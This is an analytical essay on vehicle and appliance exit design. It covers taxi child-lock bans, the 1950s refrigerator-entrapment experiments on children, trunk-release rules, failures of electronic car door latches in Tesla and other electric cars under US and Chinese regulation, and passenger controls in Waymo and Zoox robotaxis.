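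It is hard to say how much the ban has helped. The ministry's letter contains no figures on how often drivers trap passengers this way, and a general increase in crime would not show that child locks contributed to it. A certificate proves only that the lock was off on the day of the inspection. If a mechanic has only switched the lever off, the driver can switch it back on in seconds, so the ban is much stronger where the mechanic removes the lever or breaks its link to the latch.

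The ban on child locks in taxis takes away a protection that children have in their parents' car. Suppose a taxi makes 5,000 trips a year, 200 of them with a small child, and the driver always leaves the child lock on. The lock protects a child on 200 trips and confines only older passengers on the other 4,800. On most of the 200 trips, an adult in the back can fasten the child's belt and sit next to the door. A woman travelling alone has no comparable way to protect herself from the driver.

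The ban is therefore reasonable even without good crime figures, though it is a blunt solution. A better lock for taxis would be one the adult in the back seat can turn on and off but a strapped-in child cannot reach.

### Refrigerators that open from the inside

American refrigerators of the early 1950s commonly had a mechanical latch that opened only from the outside. Children who climbed in while playing, often into a discarded refrigerator, could suffocate. Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act on 2 August 1956. According to an alert from CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, manufacturers have had to fit a mechanism that lets someone open the door from inside, usually a magnetic latch, since 30 October 1958.

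Determining what a small child could open was difficult. In late 1955, researchers had about 60 children aged two to five compete at pushing the door of a box disguised as a red "Santa Claus chimney". Many could not push with more than 10 pounds of force, even with a reward for trying. Congress then asked for tests that resembled real entrapment as closely as possible. The results are in the National Bureau of Standards' *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior in Relation to Safety*, from October 1956. The refrigerator industry contributed $15,000 to the study.

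The researchers built a playhouse whose inside was the size of a refrigerator, 40 inches high, 25 wide and 18 deep. A test went as follows:

1. A researcher played ball with the child and led them gradually towards the playhouse, where a Donald Duck cartoon was showing on a small screen. The child had to go all the way in to see it.
2. Once the child was absorbed, the researcher said she was leaving. An observer closed the door, and the cartoon stopped, leaving the child in complete darkness.
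3. The observer watched through an infrared viewer while a fan supplied fresh air. Children who were moderately upset stayed in for at most three minutes, and those who were more upset came out sooner. A few calm children sat for as long as 15 minutes, apparently waiting for the film to resume.
4. When the door opened, the researcher was there to comfort the child, and the cartoon continued on another screen outside.

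They tested 201 children, aged from 21 months to just under six years. One group of 31 had a door that they could not open, so that the researchers could measure how hard they pushed. The other 170 had one of five releases:

| Release | What opened it | Children who got out |
|---|---|---|
| Movable floor with a magnetic door | A 12-pound sideways thrust on the floor, or less on the door | 12 of 16 (75%) |
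| Glowing doorknob | Turning it, pulling with 3.5 pounds or pushing with 5 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Magnetic door | A 12-pound push | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Hook latch | A steady 18-pound push | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Glowing ring on the door | A 5- to 6-pound push on the ring | 7 of 41 (17%) |

The ring needed much less force than either of the plain doors, but it had the lowest escape rate. It glowed in the dark, but the word "push" in the middle did not, and few of these children could have read it. Several pulled the ring instead and became very upset when nothing happened. The children already knew how to use a doorknob, and the share who escaped was four times as large when the same latch had a knob.

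Children who banged, slapped or kicked the door often hit it with more than the required force, but too briefly to open it. With the hook latch, some moved the door a fraction of an inch before it snapped shut again.

Older children got out much more often. Excluding the movable floor, 2 of the 28 children aged 30 months or younger got out, compared with 35 of the 54 aged 55 months or older. Both of the younger children who got out had the knob.

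Bertram's blog post *Research ethics* (2008) reproduces the abstract of the version published in 1958. According to the abstract, 24% of the children made little or no effort to escape, 39% tried purposefully and 37% acted violently, sometimes without aiming at the door. About a third came out unruffled, while 11% needed some help to calm down. Bertram doubts that a university ethics committee would approve the study today. A reader replied by quoting a follow-up of 96 of the children eight months later, in which their mothers reported very little lasting effect. Some of the children still talked about the tests, "some with pleasure, a few with resentment".

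The results are a rough guide to real entrapments. Most of the children came from well-educated families connected with government laboratories, and children of less educated parents escaped more often. The three-minute limit may have made the releases look worse than they were, since an upset child might have found the knob with more time. The fan may have made them look better, since a real refrigerator doesn't have one.

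The eventual standard set the opening force at 15 pounds, more than was needed to open the magnetic door that had defeated a third of the children. Of the 31 children whose horizontal push the researchers measured, 17 never reached 15 pounds in any direction. Kraus criticises the standard for this reason in *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children* (1985).

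Even so, the deaths declined. Kraus counted 84 children who suffocated in refrigerators or freezers in California between 1960 and 1981, in 59 incidents. A reader of Bertram's post estimates from Kraus's graph that the rate fell from about 2 deaths per million children in 1960 to less than 0.5 in 1981. The rate did not fall much until the late 1960s, which fits the 15-year life of a typical 1950s refrigerator.

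California had also made it illegal to abandon a refrigerator with its door on, and parents may have become more careful. But Kraus found no entrapments between 1972 and 1981 in refrigerators made after the Act took effect, although some newer models had reached the dumps by 1983. If better supervision had been the main cause, some children should still have died in the newer refrigerators.

The magnetic latch may have succeeded because children no longer had to find and understand a release mechanism. A child who leans on the door in a panic will open it. The panic bar on a theatre exit works on the same principle, but the latch is designed for a much weaker user.

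### Trunk releases

The refrigerator law did not cover other containers. Kraus counted another 31 children in California who suffocated in washing machines, dryers, coolers, toy boxes and similar containers. Car trunks still could not be opened from the inside for another four decades.

In 1984, William Proehl petitioned NHTSA to require a release inside every trunk. The agency refused, saying that anyone closing the lid from behind the car would see a person inside, and that the chance of someone using the release was remote. Over the next 14 years, about two dozen people wrote to the agency with the same concern, but none had data. Within three weeks in July and August 1998, 11 children died in three incidents after shutting themselves in trunks.

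NHTSA had earlier overlooked children who pull the trunk lid down from inside. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Interior Trunk Releases* (1999) reports 21 known deaths in 11 accidental entrapments between 1987 and 1999. It also cites a Centers for Disease Control count of 19 children aged six or under who died in trunks between 1987 and 1998, all from heat or from heat and lack of air. No federal database tracked such deaths, so the lack of data in 1984 was weak evidence that the problem was small.

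NHTSA convened a panel of experts, and two carmakers described their designs:

- Ford chose a T-shaped handle that glows visibly after ten seconds of light from a garage, and for up to eight hours when fully charged. A psychologist had advised the company that the natural response of a child between 18 months and four years old is to grasp an interesting object and pull it. Ford showed its handle and symbol to 27 children aged three to five, and 18 at least partly understood them.
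- General Motors fitted a handle that stays lit for 30 minutes. Most children aged three to six could use it, but the company warned that no release would get all of them out. For older cars it offered a switch that someone must move deliberately before the trunk will latch, so that a child pulling down the lid would not be trapped.

Child psychologist Lenore Terr told the panel that small children in this situation tend to "shut down" and wait for rescue. About a quarter of the subjects in the refrigerator experiment had done much the same. Even a glowing handle does not help these children, so General Motors also built a trunk that opens itself when it detects body heat and movement, as Deseret News' *Carmakers to offer inside trunk latches* reported.

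NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Interior Trunk Release* (2000) created FMVSS 401, which has required a release inside the trunk of every new passenger car since 1 September 2001. The agency left the details of the handle to manufacturers because it estimated that a full performance standard would take four or five years to write. The drawback of that choice became clearer when Inman, VanderStoep and Lynam (2003), in *Effectiveness of Manual Trunk Release Handles*, tested three different handles with three- and four-year-olds in a simulated trunk. The three-year-olds often failed, and the children responded no faster to any one handle than to the others.

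Instead of a release handle, a carmaker may fit an automatic system that detects a person in the trunk and opens it. Fitting both would be safer, because a handle helps people who can act and a sensor helps a small child who sits still. The General Motors sensor worked only when the car was in park, so it could not free a kidnapped adult on the road. Most of the trunk entrapments that Inman and colleagues cite involved crime. A false alarm from the sensor does little harm, because at worst it opens the trunk of a parked car.

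It is harder to show that FMVSS 401 has reduced deaths than it is for the refrigerator rule. More than half of the 21 known deaths happened in those three weeks of 1998, so a few later years with few or no deaths would be weak evidence that the rule worked. Like the refrigerator rule, it covered only new products, which left children exposed to the old ones for years. Two children died in Arkansas in 2009 and two more in Indiana in 2011, all in the trunks of Chevrolet Malibus from model year 2000, before the rule took effect. Lesavoy (2011), in *Indiana Car-Trunk Deaths Renew Child-Safety Fears, Recall Request*, reported that KidsAndCars.org wanted General Motors to recall its 2000 and 2001 models and add releases.

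### Who may switch off another person's exit

Nobody has a good reason to keep a person inside a refrigerator or a trunk, so the release can work for everyone, including children. But a two-year-old who opens a car's back door at 60 mph may die, so someone has to be able to prevent that. A parent is the obvious choice, because parents are responsible for the child and want what the child would want if old enough to understand.

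A taxi driver does not have that relationship with an adult passenger. Even if nearly all drivers are honest, a passenger most needs the door to open when her driver is not. The driver may warn her about a cyclist, and the car may briefly delay the door, but neither should be able to keep it shut once the car has stopped.

An ordinary child lock stays on regardless of who is in the seat. A parent who sets it for a child may later trap an adult passenger, and if the car is sold with the lock on, the new owner's passengers may first discover it in an emergency. Electronic locks could fix this by switching off after each trip and staying off until a parent turns them on again. With a light beside the rear handle, an adult passenger could also see before the car set off that the lock was on.

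The lock should also release when the supervision that justifies it ends. If a driver collapses or walks away, a child in the back may be alone in a car that is heating up. KidsAndCars.org tells parents to teach their children to climb out through the front doors, sound the horn or turn on the hazard lights, but it notes that some horns don't work when the car is off. A toddler in a harness can do none of these things. An older child could open the rear door if the lock released automatically a few minutes after the driver left. Some children would then wander into a car park, but that is usually less dangerous than being trapped in a hot car.

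## Electric car doors that fail without power

In many electric cars, door handles can stop working because a small battery has gone flat or a crash has cut its wiring, whereas a child lock disables an inside handle because someone chose to set it. Tesla popularized these doors and other carmakers copied them. After several fatal fires, China wrote a detailed standard for door handles, and the US has begun work on its own rule.

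### How an electronic latch works

A hook inside a car door grips a metal loop on the frame. In an older car, pulling the handle moves a cable or rod that frees the hook, so the passenger's hand supplies all the force. With an electronic latch, the handle or button is only a switch:

1. The passenger presses the button, which sends a signal to a controller.
2. The controller checks whether it should open the door, for instance whether the car is moving.
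3. If so, it sends current to a small motor in the latch.
4. The motor frees the hook, and the passenger pushes the door open.

Electric door latches usually draw power from a 12-volt battery, separate from the large one that drives the car. The doors can therefore fail to open even when the car has enough charge to drive 200 miles. A severe crash may damage the 12-volt battery or its wiring. Many electric cars also disconnect the large battery after a crash to protect people from electric shock, which stops it from recharging the 12-volt battery.

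An electric car door latch stays shut when it loses power. This is sensible on a motorway, where someone could fall out if the door opened whenever the battery failed. But most fail-secure locks on buildings still let people out from the inside, and this latch does not. The people in the car need a separate manual release, which the designer may not have provided.

Two Tesla models show how much this varies from door to door:

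| Door | With power | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Model 3, front, from inside | Button on the door handle | Lever in front of the window switches |
| 2022 Model 3, rear, from inside | Button | No mechanical release |
| 2021 Model Y, from outside | Electronic handle | Nothing, until someone supplies 12 volts |

The Model 3 entries come from NHTSA (2026), the report closing a petition about the car. Internet Info Agency's *NHTSA Rejects Petition to Investigate Tesla Model 3 Emergency Door Release Defect* instead reports that the petitioner described a rear release under the door pocket cover. NHTSA's account is more reliable, but if an owner and a regulator can disagree about whether a release exists, a passenger in the back has little chance of knowing.

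### Children inside and parents outside

In September 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 174,000 Model Y cars from model year 2021 after receiving nine reports of doors that would not open from outside. According to NHTSA (2025), parents typically found that they could not reopen any door after getting out to fetch a child from the back seat or putting a child in before a journey. Four of the nine people who filed reports said they had broken a window.

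The cause appeared to be low voltage from the 12-volt battery, and none of the nine reported seeing a warning beforehand. Tesla's manual explains how to restore power from outside by connecting a separate 12-volt source to two points on the car. Few parents carry one, and NHTSA suggested that the procedure might not be well known. The cabin has manual releases, but a small child may be unable to reach or work them.

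Nine reports from 174,290 cars is a low rate, about one in 19,000, but it may understate the problem because people who break a window and replace the battery may never write to a regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Owner Complaints Rise in US Door-Handle Defect Probe* (2025) reported that more complaints arrived within days of the inquiry's opening, several about children locked inside.

The agency limited the inquiry to opening the doors from outside, because the car had a manual way to open them from inside but not from outside. It said it would keep monitoring reports of people who could not get out. A manual release inside the cabin may be enough for an adult in the front seat, but it can't replace one outside for a toddler strapped into the back, who can get out only if someone else opens the door.

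### A lever its owner could not find

Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, says his 2022 Model 3 lost power and caught fire after a head-on collision in 2023. The front door had a working manual release, but he didn't know where to look and could not find it. Scientific American's *Tesla’s electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* describes how he climbed into the back and escaped through a rear window.

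The lever has no label. The owner's manual shows where it is, but a friend in the passenger seat has probably never opened the manual. It says to use the lever only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary, so owners have little reason to practise with it. They get used to pressing the button on ordinary trips, and if the button is dead in an emergency, nothing on it shows that there is a lever a few inches away.

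Suppose 100 people are in cars that have crashed, lost power and caught fire. The manual door release works for 98 of them, but only 60% of people can find it in time, so about 59 get out. Making the release obvious to everyone would save about 39 more people, while making the mechanism perfect would save only about one more.

Smoke makes this worse because people have to search by touch. A familiar control helps in the dark, as the doorknob did in the refrigerator experiments, but an unlabelled lever that people don't normally use lacks that advantage.

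Lexus's two-pull handle avoids much of the problem because someone who keeps pulling on a door that won't open may get out without reading any instructions.

### How many people have died

Bloomberg News found that at least 15 people died over about a decade in a dozen incidents in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, says that in several cases people survived the impact but died or were seriously injured in the fire.

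These cases are good evidence that the danger is real, but they don't show how many of the 15 people who died would have lived with ordinary handles. A crash can jam any door, and some of the victims may have been unconscious or already dying. There is also no matching count for cars with mechanical handles, so nobody can calculate the added risk from Bloomberg's figure. That figure may also be too low, since reporters could have missed incidents.

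The Chinese statistics are harder to interpret. Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* cites a national accident database in which accidents attributed to door-handle failures rose by 47% in 2024, and hidden handles accounted for 82% of them. Gasgoo doesn't give the number of accidents. If 82% of the cars in the comparison also had hidden handles, the figure would show no extra risk.

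Two fatal crashes involving the Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric saloon, illustrate the danger. In one, three university students reportedly could not find the release inside the door's storage compartment before the car caught fire (Zlatev, 2026, *Tesla door handles affected by largest recall in automobile history*). In the other, in Chengdu in October 2025, passers-by could not open the doors to pull the driver out. A later technical appraisal found that this was because the low-voltage system had lost power, according to a report linked from Caixin's *车内应急机械拉手不易识别 特斯拉等九家企业召回汽车近430万辆* (2026).

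A well-marked lever inside might have saved the students, but an unconscious driver in Chengdu needed a handle that worked from outside.

### The American decision

Clouse asked NHTSA to open a defect investigation into about 179,000 Model 3 cars from model year 2022. In December 2025 the agency had only begun to review whether to open one, although Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Probes Tesla Model 3 Emergency Door Release* (2025) reported that it already had. NHTSA refused the request in a notice published on 24 July 2026.

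NHTSA agreed with Clouse that a hidden or hard-to-find release could keep people from escaping a crash or fire, and that this could kill them. But the only complaint it had found about the release in these cars concerned Clouse's own car. It also concluded that the door-lock standard, FMVSS 206, does not specify where a manual release must be or how it must be labelled.

Having only one complaint is weak evidence that the lever is easy to find, because most owners never need it and people who die looking for it can't complain. NHTSA made a similar mistake with trunk releases in 1984.

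NHTSA described the manual's instructions at length, but it mainly concluded that a new rule would be a better remedy than a defect investigation. *Need a mechanical door release?* (2026), a blog post, sums up the agency's position as "Read the manual," which is a little unfair. In the same notice, NHTSA granted a separate petition from a Californian engineer for a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all vehicles. The engineer wants manual releases that are "intuitively obvious" and work after a total electrical failure.

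Unlike an investigation of a single model year, a rule would cover every carmaker. But it would apply only to new cars, so the 179,000 cars in Clouse's petition would still have unlabelled levers and no release on the rear doors.

A rule could also take a long time. Granting the petition means only that the agency will gather information and comments before deciding whether to write a standard. The engineer asked for the standard to apply from 1 January 2030. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Bloomberg that he did not expect carmakers to have to comply before then, even if the work went quickly. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety told Scientific American that the rule was not on the agency's agenda for 2026 and that other vehicle-safety rules had taken up to 15 years.

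Congress could speed this up. In May 2026, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce advanced a bill that would make NHTSA require readily accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches. Neither chamber had passed it when NHTSA announced its decision. As Scientific American describes it, the bill covers releases inside the car, so it would not help a parent locked out while a child is in the back seat. A separate bill from Representative Robin Kelly of Illinois would also require a way for emergency crews to get in when the power fails.

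### What China's standard requires

China issued GB 48001-2026, its safety standard for car door handles, on 28 January 2026. More than 40 companies, including Geely, BYD and Volkswagen China, helped write it.

China's new door handle standard requires every car door except the tailgate to have a mechanical release handle both inside and outside (Li, 2026, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*). Carmakers can keep an electric button for everyday use, and Internet Info Agency (2026) notes that the standard does not ban concealed designs outright. Many news reports still call it a ban on hidden door handles. For example, The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles* (2026) says China will ban "concealed door handles" from 2027. Michigan Public (2026) more accurately describes the standard as a ban on handles that are exclusively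 electronic.

Some flush handles will still have to go. Gasgoo's account of the standard explains what the outside handle must do:

- It must let someone open the door without tools, even after the airbags have gone off or the drive battery has caught fire. More than one pull is acceptable.
- It must be within a set area of the door or frame, with enough space around it for a hand. Carmakers check the space with a standard test block.
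- It must withstand a force of at least 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram object, and still work afterwards.

A handle that sits flat against the door would fail these requirements if it moves out only under electric power, but it might pass if someone can pull it out by hand.

The standard requires each door to have at least one mechanical interior handle that works independently of the door's other functions. The handle must be in plain view, and either on the door or within 300 millimetres of its edge. When the latch is in the door, the handle must be forward of the "R-point" for that row of seats, which is roughly where a seated person's hip would be. It must also be level with the R-point or up to 680 millimetres above it, which should rule out most releases at the bottom of a door pocket.

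The handle must also have a permanent, high-contrast symbol that is visible in the dark. Gasgoo gives the symbol's minimum size as 10 by 7 millimetres, while All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles* gives 3.9 by 2.8 inches, ten times as large in each dimension. The larger figure is probably a conversion error, since the accompanying instructions need letters only 6 millimetres high. A symbol the size of a fingernail may help someone glancing at the door on an ordinary day, but it will be hard to see through smoke. The rules on position are likely to matter more, because they require the handle to be where people naturally reach.

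Cars with electric latches must have doors that still open mechanically in two tests, one after testers cut the power to a stationary car and one after they crash the car. A worse crash could still jam the door, but the crash test should catch designs in which an ordinary collision breaks the mechanical release cable along with the wiring.

The standard takes effect in stages:

| From | Models seeking approval | Models already approved |
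|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Most requirements | No requirements yet |
| 1 January 2028 | All requirements | No requirements yet |
| 1 January 2029 | All requirements | All requirements |

Carmakers can therefore go on selling existing models with the old doors until the end of 2028.

### Stickers and software for existing cars

China has also acted on cars already on the road. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles, nearly 3 million of them Teslas. Electrek's *Tesla recalls nearly 3 million cars in China over door escape risk* points out that the problem was the manual release inside, not the flush handle outside. The regulator's notice, reprinted in IT之家's *涉及机械拉手，特斯拉召回部分Model 3、Model Y* (2026), says the release is too close in colour to the surrounding trim, which makes it hard to identify and use. 每日经济新闻 reports that another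 recall concerned a sliding rear door whose release was under a cover with no text label.

Tesla's remedy is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows after an accident, neither of which changes the door mechanism. *因“门把手”问题，特斯拉中国召回近300万辆车，车主“蒙了* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that Tesla's customer service said owners could collect the labels from service centres over three years, when they came in for maintenance or repairs. If owners did so at a steady rate, half the cars that need a label would still lack one after 18 months, and would be carrying passengers who have never seen the lever.

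The label is still worth having. Its main benefit probably comes before a crash, when a passenger notices it and learns that the lever exists.

Unlike the label, the window update can fail when power is lost, because the windows use the same low-voltage supply as the doors. If, for example, a window takes four seconds to open fully and the crash cuts the power after one, this common-cause failure would leave the doors shut and the window only a quarter of the way down. But if the power lasts long enough, an open window gives a conscious passenger another way out and lets a rescuer reach in for the manual release, which would partly make up for the lack of a mechanical handle outside.

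Three days after the recalls, The National reported that no carmaker had told NHTSA of plans for a similar recall in the US.

### The carmakers' case

Tesla did not respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg, Reuters or Scientific American, so most of the case for these doors comes from other accounts of the design. Hidden handles improve a car's appearance and reduce drag a little, which helps an electric car go farther on a charge. But hiding the release inside the car does not reduce drag, and even a flush outside handle can open the door through a mechanical cable.

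Carmakers can also point out that the doors comply with American rules, and NHTSA's decision supports them, at least on labels and location. But the agency treated the lack of a requirement as a reason to consider writing one, not as evidence that the doors were safe. Bloomberg has reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted on electric doors even after people inside the company raised safety concerns.

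The Chinese carmaker Leapmotor stressed that its recall involved only a warning label and window software, and said it was following the recall process out of responsibility to its users. The repair is small, but a missing label can be a serious fault when the lever works but people die because they cannot find it.

The cost of new hardware is a more substantial objection. Carscoops' *Tesla’s Hidden Door Handle Drama Could Change Every New Car In America* (2026) reports that BMW has made separate door hardware for the Chinese version of its iX3, and argues that building one door to meet the strictest rule anywhere is cheaper. If carmakers agree, China's standard may bring mechanical handles to American buyers years before any American rule takes effect. Hong Kong has also moved to stop new electric cars from relying on electronic handles alone. Tesla and Rivian have begun redesigning their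 handles and manual releases, according to Begeek's *Tesla pousse les autorités américaines à revoir les règles sur les poignées* (2026).

Rear doors are the hardest to get right because a mechanical handle that works regardless of the software also lets a three-year-old open the door at 60 mph. The Chinese standard is partly meant to prevent handles from opening accidentally when a car rolls over, according to the news site Huanqiu, but preventing that does not stop a child from pulling a handle on purpose. Leaving out the mechanical release protects the child while the car is moving, but it can trap everyone in the back during a fire. A better arrangement would be an obvious mechanical handle with a child lock that a parent can set, and an outside handle that still works if the child cannot get out alone.

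## Robotaxis and the passengers inside them

A passenger in a driverless taxi can usually open the door once the car has stopped. Stopping the car is harder, and getting it to drive away from danger may be impossible, because there is no driver to ask. Six incidents in the US and China, reported between January 2025 and April 2026, show that the control a passenger needs depends on the danger.

### What a passenger can control

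Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was giving more than 450,000 paid driverless rides a week by January 2026. That month it sent California's regulator an updated Passenger Safety Plan, attached to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Apart from the door handle, the controls it offers riders are mostly buttons on a touchscreen or in the phone app:

| Control | What it does | What it depends on |
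|---|---|---|
| Inside door handle | Opens the door of a stopped car on the second pull | A passenger who knows to pull twice |
| "Pull over" | Ends the trip early at a place the car selects | The driving software |
| "Pull ahead" | Moves the car from the drop-off point to the next suitable stopping place | The driving software |
| "Lock Door" | Locks the doors | The screen |
| Horn | Attracts attention | The screen or app |
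| Rider Support | Connects the passenger to an agent | A working link and a free agent |
| 911 button | Calls the emergency services | The passenger's phone and a mobile network |

When a passenger presses "Pull over", the car confirms the request on the screen and through the speakers, then keeps driving while the software looks for a place to stop. This makes the button quite different from a factory emergency stop. The software takes account of parking laws, free space at the kerb, other road users and possible congestion. Waymo uses the same method when the car has to stop because of a fault.

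Once the car has stopped, the passenger can open the door. If the sensors detect an approaching cyclist or other road user, the car gives a visible and audible warning. Lexus's Safe Exit Assist can also disable the door switch.

To leave a moving car, a passenger presses "Pull over" and waits for it to find a place to stop. Exit is therefore not always immediate, although Waymo has said that "passengers can pause their ride and exit the vehicle at any time", according to InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo*.

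*Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) reports that a Waymo cannot continue its journey while a door is ajar, and that the company has begun paying gig workers to close doors that riders leave open. A passenger can therefore keep a stopped car in place by opening a door, as passengers did on the stranded train at Kentish Town, though Waymo probably did not intend the door as a stop control.

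Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but the company tells riders not to touch them. Police may drive the car after a Waymo agent authorises them to switch it to manual mode.

Zoox, a rival whose vehicle has no equipment for a human driver, gives its passengers more physical controls. Its *Rider Manual* (2025) shows an emergency call button above each row of seats and an emergency door handle beside each row. In smoke, a fixed handle should be easier to find than a button on a screen, if the passenger noticed it when getting in.

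None of these controls helps someone who is unconscious or asleep, like the Los Angeles rider in The Star's report whose door firefighters opened.

### Getting out

On 7 January 2026, a Waymo drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the empty car continued along the tracks near another train. Nobody reported a collision or an injury, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* (2026). WMMO's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* adds that the area was under construction and that the light rail there was less than a year old.

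The passenger was right to leave, although Waymo tells riders on a help page to stay in the car with their seat belts fastened if it stops unexpectedly. That is good advice on most streets, where the main danger is passing traffic, but it could be fatal on a railway. Waymo (2026) told the Californian regulator later that month that riders may use their own judgement and leave. The company also leaves the door under their control. If the software could have locked the door to enforce the advice, the passenger's ability to leave would have depended on the same system that had driven onto the tracks.

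The exit protected the passenger but not the people on the trains. The car could presumably drive on only because the door was shut again, so leaving it open might have kept the car in front of a train. Someone running from a train cannot be expected to work this out, so someone else has to be responsible for moving the car. Andrew Maynard, a professor who studies emerging technologies, told a local television station that Waymo has a team that can drive a car off the tracks manually or send it instructions. In the plan it filed three weeks later, Waymo said its cars are designed to avoid stopping on rail tracks, but the passenger in Phoenix needed the door because that design had failed.

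Becky Navarro said that in April 2025 a Waymo stopped on the MoPac Expressway in Austin and would not move or let her and her companions out. She said the doors unlocked only after she threatened to broadcast live on TikTok. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* describes her video, in which she argues with a support agent while the screen displays "please exit now" and a voice repeatedly warns of approaching vehicles.

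Waymo gave a different account. It said the riders had pressed "Pull over" and the car had stopped at the side of a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. According to the company, they could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. Waymo also said its support staff had never unlocked the door remotely.

The two sides disagree about where the car stopped, but both may have been honest about the door. A passenger who pulled the handle once without opening the door could conclude that the car had locked her in. If someone tried again a few minutes later and it opened, just after she had threatened to go live, she would naturally think the agent had released it. IBTimes UK cites no door records that could settle the question.

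Many ordinary cars also require two pulls of the handle to satisfy US door-lock rules, but a taxi driver would tell the passenger to "pull it again". In a robotaxi, the screen or a support agent has to give that instruction, and "please exit now" does not explain how to open the door. The spoken warning added to the confusion because the passengers heard the car tell them to leave and also warn them not to. Both messages may have been correct, since the trip was over and traffic was passing. "Pull the handle twice, on the sidewalk side" would have told them how to get out and how to avoid the traffic.

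### Getting the car to stop

Mike Johns, an AI consultant, nearly missed his flight when the Waymo taking him to Phoenix airport circled a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona, eight times. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reports that a support agent spoke to him through the speakers and suggested a "routing issue". The agent could not control the car directly but was "trying to pull it over", and told Johns to use his app. Johns told the agent that he could not get out, and he suspected that the agent was an AI. The problem took five to seven minutes to solve.

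Nobody was hurt, and a car park at low speed is about the safest setting for such a fault. But a working door was little use to Johns while the car kept moving, and "Pull over" relies on the same driving software that may have gone wrong.

The argument for letting passengers stop the car directly is that they know things it may not detect, such as chest pain, a smell of burning or a child who has slipped out of a seat belt. A passenger who smells smoke should be able to stop the car without waiting for the software to find legal parking. Reuters mentions a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Pony.ai that caught fire on a Beijing road.

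The argument against a passenger stop button is that a sudden stop can be more dangerous than the original problem. Waymo's approved operating area in California includes freeways, where a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Passengers may also press the button because they are drunk, curious or annoyed about the route, and an unnecessary stop can injure people in other cars or block an ambulance.

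Suppose passengers press a direct stop button 900 times a year on city streets and 100 times on freeways. If an immediate stop causes a collision once in 1,000 presses on streets and once in 20 on freeways, the year's presses would cause about one collision on streets and five on freeways. Since the freeway presses would cause most of the collisions, the button could work differently on freeways than on city streets.

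On a slow road, pressing it could give the software 30 seconds to find a good place to stop. If the car were still moving after that, a separate, simpler controller would stop it in the lane and turn on the hazard lights. On a freeway, the car would head for the nearest shoulder or exit, and the separate controller would stop it only if the main software failed. Johns would have been out of the car and in the car park within a minute. The passenger would never have to convince anyone that the emergency was real, and the rule is simple enough to print on a card in the car.

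Such a controller would add cost, and it could brake at a bad moment, such as when the car is on a level crossing. It would need a few fixed exceptions based on maps. But the Phoenix incident happened on recently built track, so a map may be out of date where an exception is needed.

### Getting the car to drive away

In San Francisco in January 2026, an attacker stood for six minutes beside a Waymo with a passenger inside. The car would not move because a person was near it, and getting out was unsafe. The passenger needed the car to leave, so a stop button would not have helped, and neither did a working door.

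Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan, dated the same month, covers hostile people. Waymo first tries to keep cars away from trouble, for example by routing the fleet around an area. If trouble still occurs, the rider can sound the horn or report an urgent need for help, and staff can call the police. The car can also play messages to people outside, such as "Stop. Authorities are on their way." These measures may scare off an attacker but do not move the car.

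If someone tampers with a robotaxi's external sensors, the car comes to a safe stop, or stays stopped, until it is safe to proceed. This security measure makes sense because a car with a covered sensor may not detect a pedestrian. But it also means that an attacker may only have to stand close to the car or interfere with a sensor to hold it in place.

Waymo's remote staff have little power to drive the car away. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless cars, reports Waymo's statement that it uses no remote drivers. Its remote assistants advise the software, for example on how to get around an obstacle, but the software stays in control. Under the safety plan, specially trained agents can reposition a car at very low speed over a very short distance in very limited circumstances, such as moving it from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.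 Waymo could consider whether to allow such moves during an attack.

A human taxi driver would probably have driven away from the attacker in San Francisco within seconds. The passenger can hear threats and see a fist hitting the window, while the software may detect only a pedestrian who is too close. Waiting inside can also be dangerous, since locked doors give little protection if the car is set on fire. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators set fire to at least six Waymo cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

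A control that made the car move whenever a passenger demanded it would put other people at risk. The person beside the car might be a police officer, a child or someone the passenger has just robbed. A drunk passenger might not see somebody crouching by the wheel. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, which shows the danger of moving near a person. It would also be unclear who was responsible for an injury, since the passenger gave the order but did not steer.

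Suppose passengers press a "drive away" button 1,000 times in a year, and only 20 of them are under attack. If the car drives away every time and injures a bystander once in 100 presses, it injures 10 people. If one attack in four would otherwise injure a passenger, the button prevents at most 5 passenger injuries. Now suppose a trained person checks the camera images first and approves 18 of the 20 genuine requests and 10 of the others. The car then drives away 28 times a year, injures a bystander about once every four years, and prevents four or five passenger injuries a year.

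A conditional override therefore seems right here, though San Francisco's condition, that nobody be nearby, was badly chosen. The car should only have to confirm that its path is clear. If the attacker is at the rear door and the road ahead is empty, the car could creep forward, check that nobody is holding on, and then speed up. If people surround the car, it has to stay where it is.

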